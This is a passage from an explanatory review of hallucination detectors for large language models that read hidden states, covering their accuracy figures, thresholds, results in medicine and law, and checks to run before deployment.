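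| Style | AUROC | Best cut-off | Wrong statements classified as correct | Correct statements classified as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.81 | 0.64 | 26% | 26% |
| Patient | 0.73 | 0.97 | 22% | 49% |
| Clinical note | 0.68 | 1.00 | 65% | 16% |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 0.04 | 19% | 55% |

With the same cut-off, the probe missed 26% of the wrong statements in textbook prose and 65% of those in clinical notes. Both sets covered the same 100 questions, so the subject matter can't explain the difference.

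The best cut-off is a less reliable measure of the shift. Each cut-off comes from only 200 statements, and moving it from 0.5 to 0.97 for patient-style text raised accuracy by 3 points. Mishra and colleagues also chose the best layer separately for each style, so some of the change in cut-off may come from switching layers, which a deployed detector would not normally do.

A method in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) can, with high probability, keep the false-alarm rate below a limit chosen in advance, given enough calibration prompts on which the model did not hallucinate. It compares each new score with the scores of those prompts. But the guarantee holds only while new questions resemble the calibration prompts, and it does not limit how many false answers the detector misses.

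### What have researchers found in medicine and law?

There is little direct evidence on whether these detectors can be relied on in safety-critical use. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or model evaluations.

Mishra and colleagues' probes for the four models had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80 on MedQA, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA, with the answers unchanged, made no difference. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from how MedMCQA's writers constructed the wrong answers.

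Answer length may also be part of the cause. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten statements, but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. The MedQA probes scored 0.73 on MedMCQA when Claude had rewritten those answers too. When Mishra and colleagues trained and tested probes on the original MedQA answers, the average was only 0.65. Part of the fall therefore seems to come from losing features of Claude's writing, and 0.65 may be a better estimate of how well these probes work on ordinary exam answers.

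Some of the errors would be serious in a clinic. Llama's probe gave a probability of 1.000 of being correct to a statement that a 62-year-old's worsening finger-joint pain was caused by the immune system attacking the cartilage. That explanation is plausible for rheumatoid arthritis, but the patient had osteoarthritis. The probe gave 0.000 to a correct statement that the drug bromocriptine was not the likely cause of a patient's symptoms, apparently because of the word "not". Mishra and colleagues conclude that probes with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 are not good enough for monitoring what patients see.

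All of these statements were supplied to the models. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used long answers that the models wrote themselves. Their supervised probes score each token as it is generated to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. For training and testing, Claude searched the web and labelled each detail as supported or not. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts held out of training.

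| Method | AUROC | Invented details caught when it flags 10% of supported ones |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 26% |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.91 | 71% |

This is the best evidence for using hidden states in medicine, because the probes were tested on new prompts and far outperformed output-based methods. The bell-curve formula predicts that a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 would catch 72% of invented details at this threshold, so the assumption behind the worked example is reasonable here. But if 5% of the details were invented, only 27% of the alarms would be correct, and 29% of the invented details would go undetected. Obeso and colleagues call this insufficient for high-stakes use.

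Errors in the labels make it hard to know the probes' true miss rate. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled details. When the researchers inserted known errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. At these rates, if 20% of the details in an answer were invented, only about 56% of those labelled as invented really would be.

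The evidence for law is weaker still. Obeso and colleagues included questions about landmark court cases in their prompts, and they show a probe flagging invented details in one long legal answer. One example is too few to estimate how often the probe would detect an invented precedent. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison, HaloScope performed close to chance on both the medical and the legal dataset, though their version differed from the original method.

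Detectors that look for invented details can also miss false claims about real things. An answer that recommends a real drug for the wrong condition may contain no invented name, date or number. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors involve a false relation between things that exist. Their labelling process catches some of these errors because it sometimes marks whole phrases, but they don't claim to detect them reliably.

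### Where could a detector help?

Low precision matters less if an alarm only triggers another check. In the worked example, the detector with an AUROC of 0.91 flags 3,010 of the 10,000 answers. If a slower check examined only those and made no mistakes, it would find 90% of the false answers with 30% of the work of checking every answer. False answers would fall from 5% to about 0.5% of the answers that reach users. The detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would send 64% of answers to the slower check, so it would save much less work.

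A person or another system can do the slower check. For example, *CuraView* (2026) compares statements in hospital discharge summaries with patients' electronic records. This works because the records contain the relevant facts. A general medical question has no such record, so checking an answer to it would require a reliable outside source.

Hidden states suit the first stage because they are fast to read. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), the final calculation takes less than half a millisecond, though most of the computation goes into running the separate "observer" model that produces the hidden states. The observer processes the finished answer, so the method doesn't need access to the model that wrote it.

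Obeso and colleagues found that a probe attached to one model can also detect hallucinations in another model's answers, with an AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. Probes may therefore be useful for checking commercial models whose hidden states are inaccessible. By contrast, Su and colleagues found that MIND did much worse when its training text came from another model. However, every probe in Obeso and colleagues' study did better on answers from smaller models than on those from larger ones. Upgrading the model that writes the answers could therefore make the detector worse, perhaps because the probe's own model doesn't encode the facts needed to detect the remaining errors.

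Performance also depends on the length of the answers in the training data. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, no matter how many short examples they used. Most results for unsupervised detectors come from short answers, so they may overstate performance on a long medical or legal explanation.

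A detector could also decide which model answers a question. *DRIFT*, which is unrelated to the probe of the same name in *PARALLAX*, reads the hidden states of the question before the model has written anything. It predicts whether the answer will be correct and would send risky questions to a stronger model. The prediction adds less than 0.1% to the computation needed for a single token. The detector is supervised, trained on answers that GPT-4o graded. With Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.87 using the question alone and 0.94 using the answer as well.

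In *DRIFT*'s test of selective answering on TriviaQA, Qwen was 85.7% accurate when it answered every question and 91.6% accurate after the system set aside the 20% of questions with the lowest confidence. At those rates, Qwen would get 143 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. Setting aside 200 questions would stop 76 of those errors, or about half, and the other 67 would still reach users. The system would also withhold 124 correct answers.

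The starting figure is doubtful, because *DRIFT* elsewhere gives Qwen's accuracy on the same dataset as 56.7%. It also doesn't report how well a stronger model answered the questions set aside, so the benefit of the full system is unknown. *DRIFT* acknowledges that its method can't detect errors that come from false training data or faulty reasoning. A model is likely to be confidently wrong in those cases.

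Predicting errors before the model answers may be harder in medicine. *HARISSA* (2026) uses probes to decide how much computation a model on a local device should spend on each question. The hidden state after the answer predicted correctness better than the one before it, which was a weak predictor on the medical tasks. Tuning therefore disabled the option to skip a step based on the early prediction, even though the slow reasoning mode used about eight times as much computation as a direct answer.

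A system can also refuse to answer when the detector raises an alarm. Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Without monitoring, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Monitoring raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of its correct answers.

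### What should someone check before using one?

Safety-critical use first requires a labelled sample of the answers the system will actually produce, because very high scores on other data can mislead. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.986 for a supervised detector. In its version of TriviaQA, the correct answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from a small Gemma model, so a detector could score well by recognising each answer's source. Its other dataset was HaluEval, where the text alone can reveal the label.

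Measuring how often a detector catches false answers takes a large labelled sample. Estimating a catch rate of about 90% to within 3 percentage points requires roughly 380 false answers. If 5% of answers are false, a random sample would need about 7,700 labelled answers to contain that many, and HaloScope's 100 labelled pairs would contain about five. Labelling more of the suspicious answers can reduce the total. Still, the requirement removes much of the appeal of an unsupervised method, which may need few labels to build a score but needs as many as any other detector to establish how often that score misses an error.

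The next step is to choose the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is. Alvi and colleagues use a common rule called Youden's J, which maximises the share of false answers caught minus the share of true answers flagged. This amounts to treating a missed false answer as $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as harmful as a false alarm, where $\pi$ is the share of answers that are false. The ratio is 1 if half of the answers are false, 19 if 5% are and 99 if 1% are. In a hospital, the relative harm of the two mistakes doesn't depend on the error rate in this way, so the hospital would have to set the ratio itself.

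The most harmful errors need to be counted separately. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions for which clinicians had marked the high-risk wrong answers. The serious errors were concentrated in a small group of questions, so an average over the whole test could easily hide them. Cheang and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for associated hallucinations, which their probes often missed, and adding an outside fact check. Even a detector that catches all 60 dangerous errors in a test could have a true miss rate of nearly 5%.

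Better sources may prevent more harm than a better detector. In the radiology study, high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6% when the models received accurate evidence written by clinicians, though a user would rarely have evidence this accurate for every question.

It is also worth testing whether hidden states add anything to signals that are easier to collect. When Mishra and colleagues asked their two larger models whether an answer was correct, the probability of "Yes" worked about as well as the probe. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* combined several output-based signals and then added hidden states, which raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. A gain of 0.004 would rarely justify the extra work of collecting hidden states.

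Checks have to continue after launch, and they must include answers that the detector passed. In the worked example, 6,990 answers pass and 50 of them are false, so a reviewer would find about one error in every 140 answers. Checking them is tedious, but it is the only way to notice the downward shift in scores that makes the alarms look better. Any change to the model, the prompt or the type of question is a reason to measure the rates again. Hardware can also matter a little, since Mishra and colleagues found that collecting the hidden states on different processors could move an AUROC by about 0.02.
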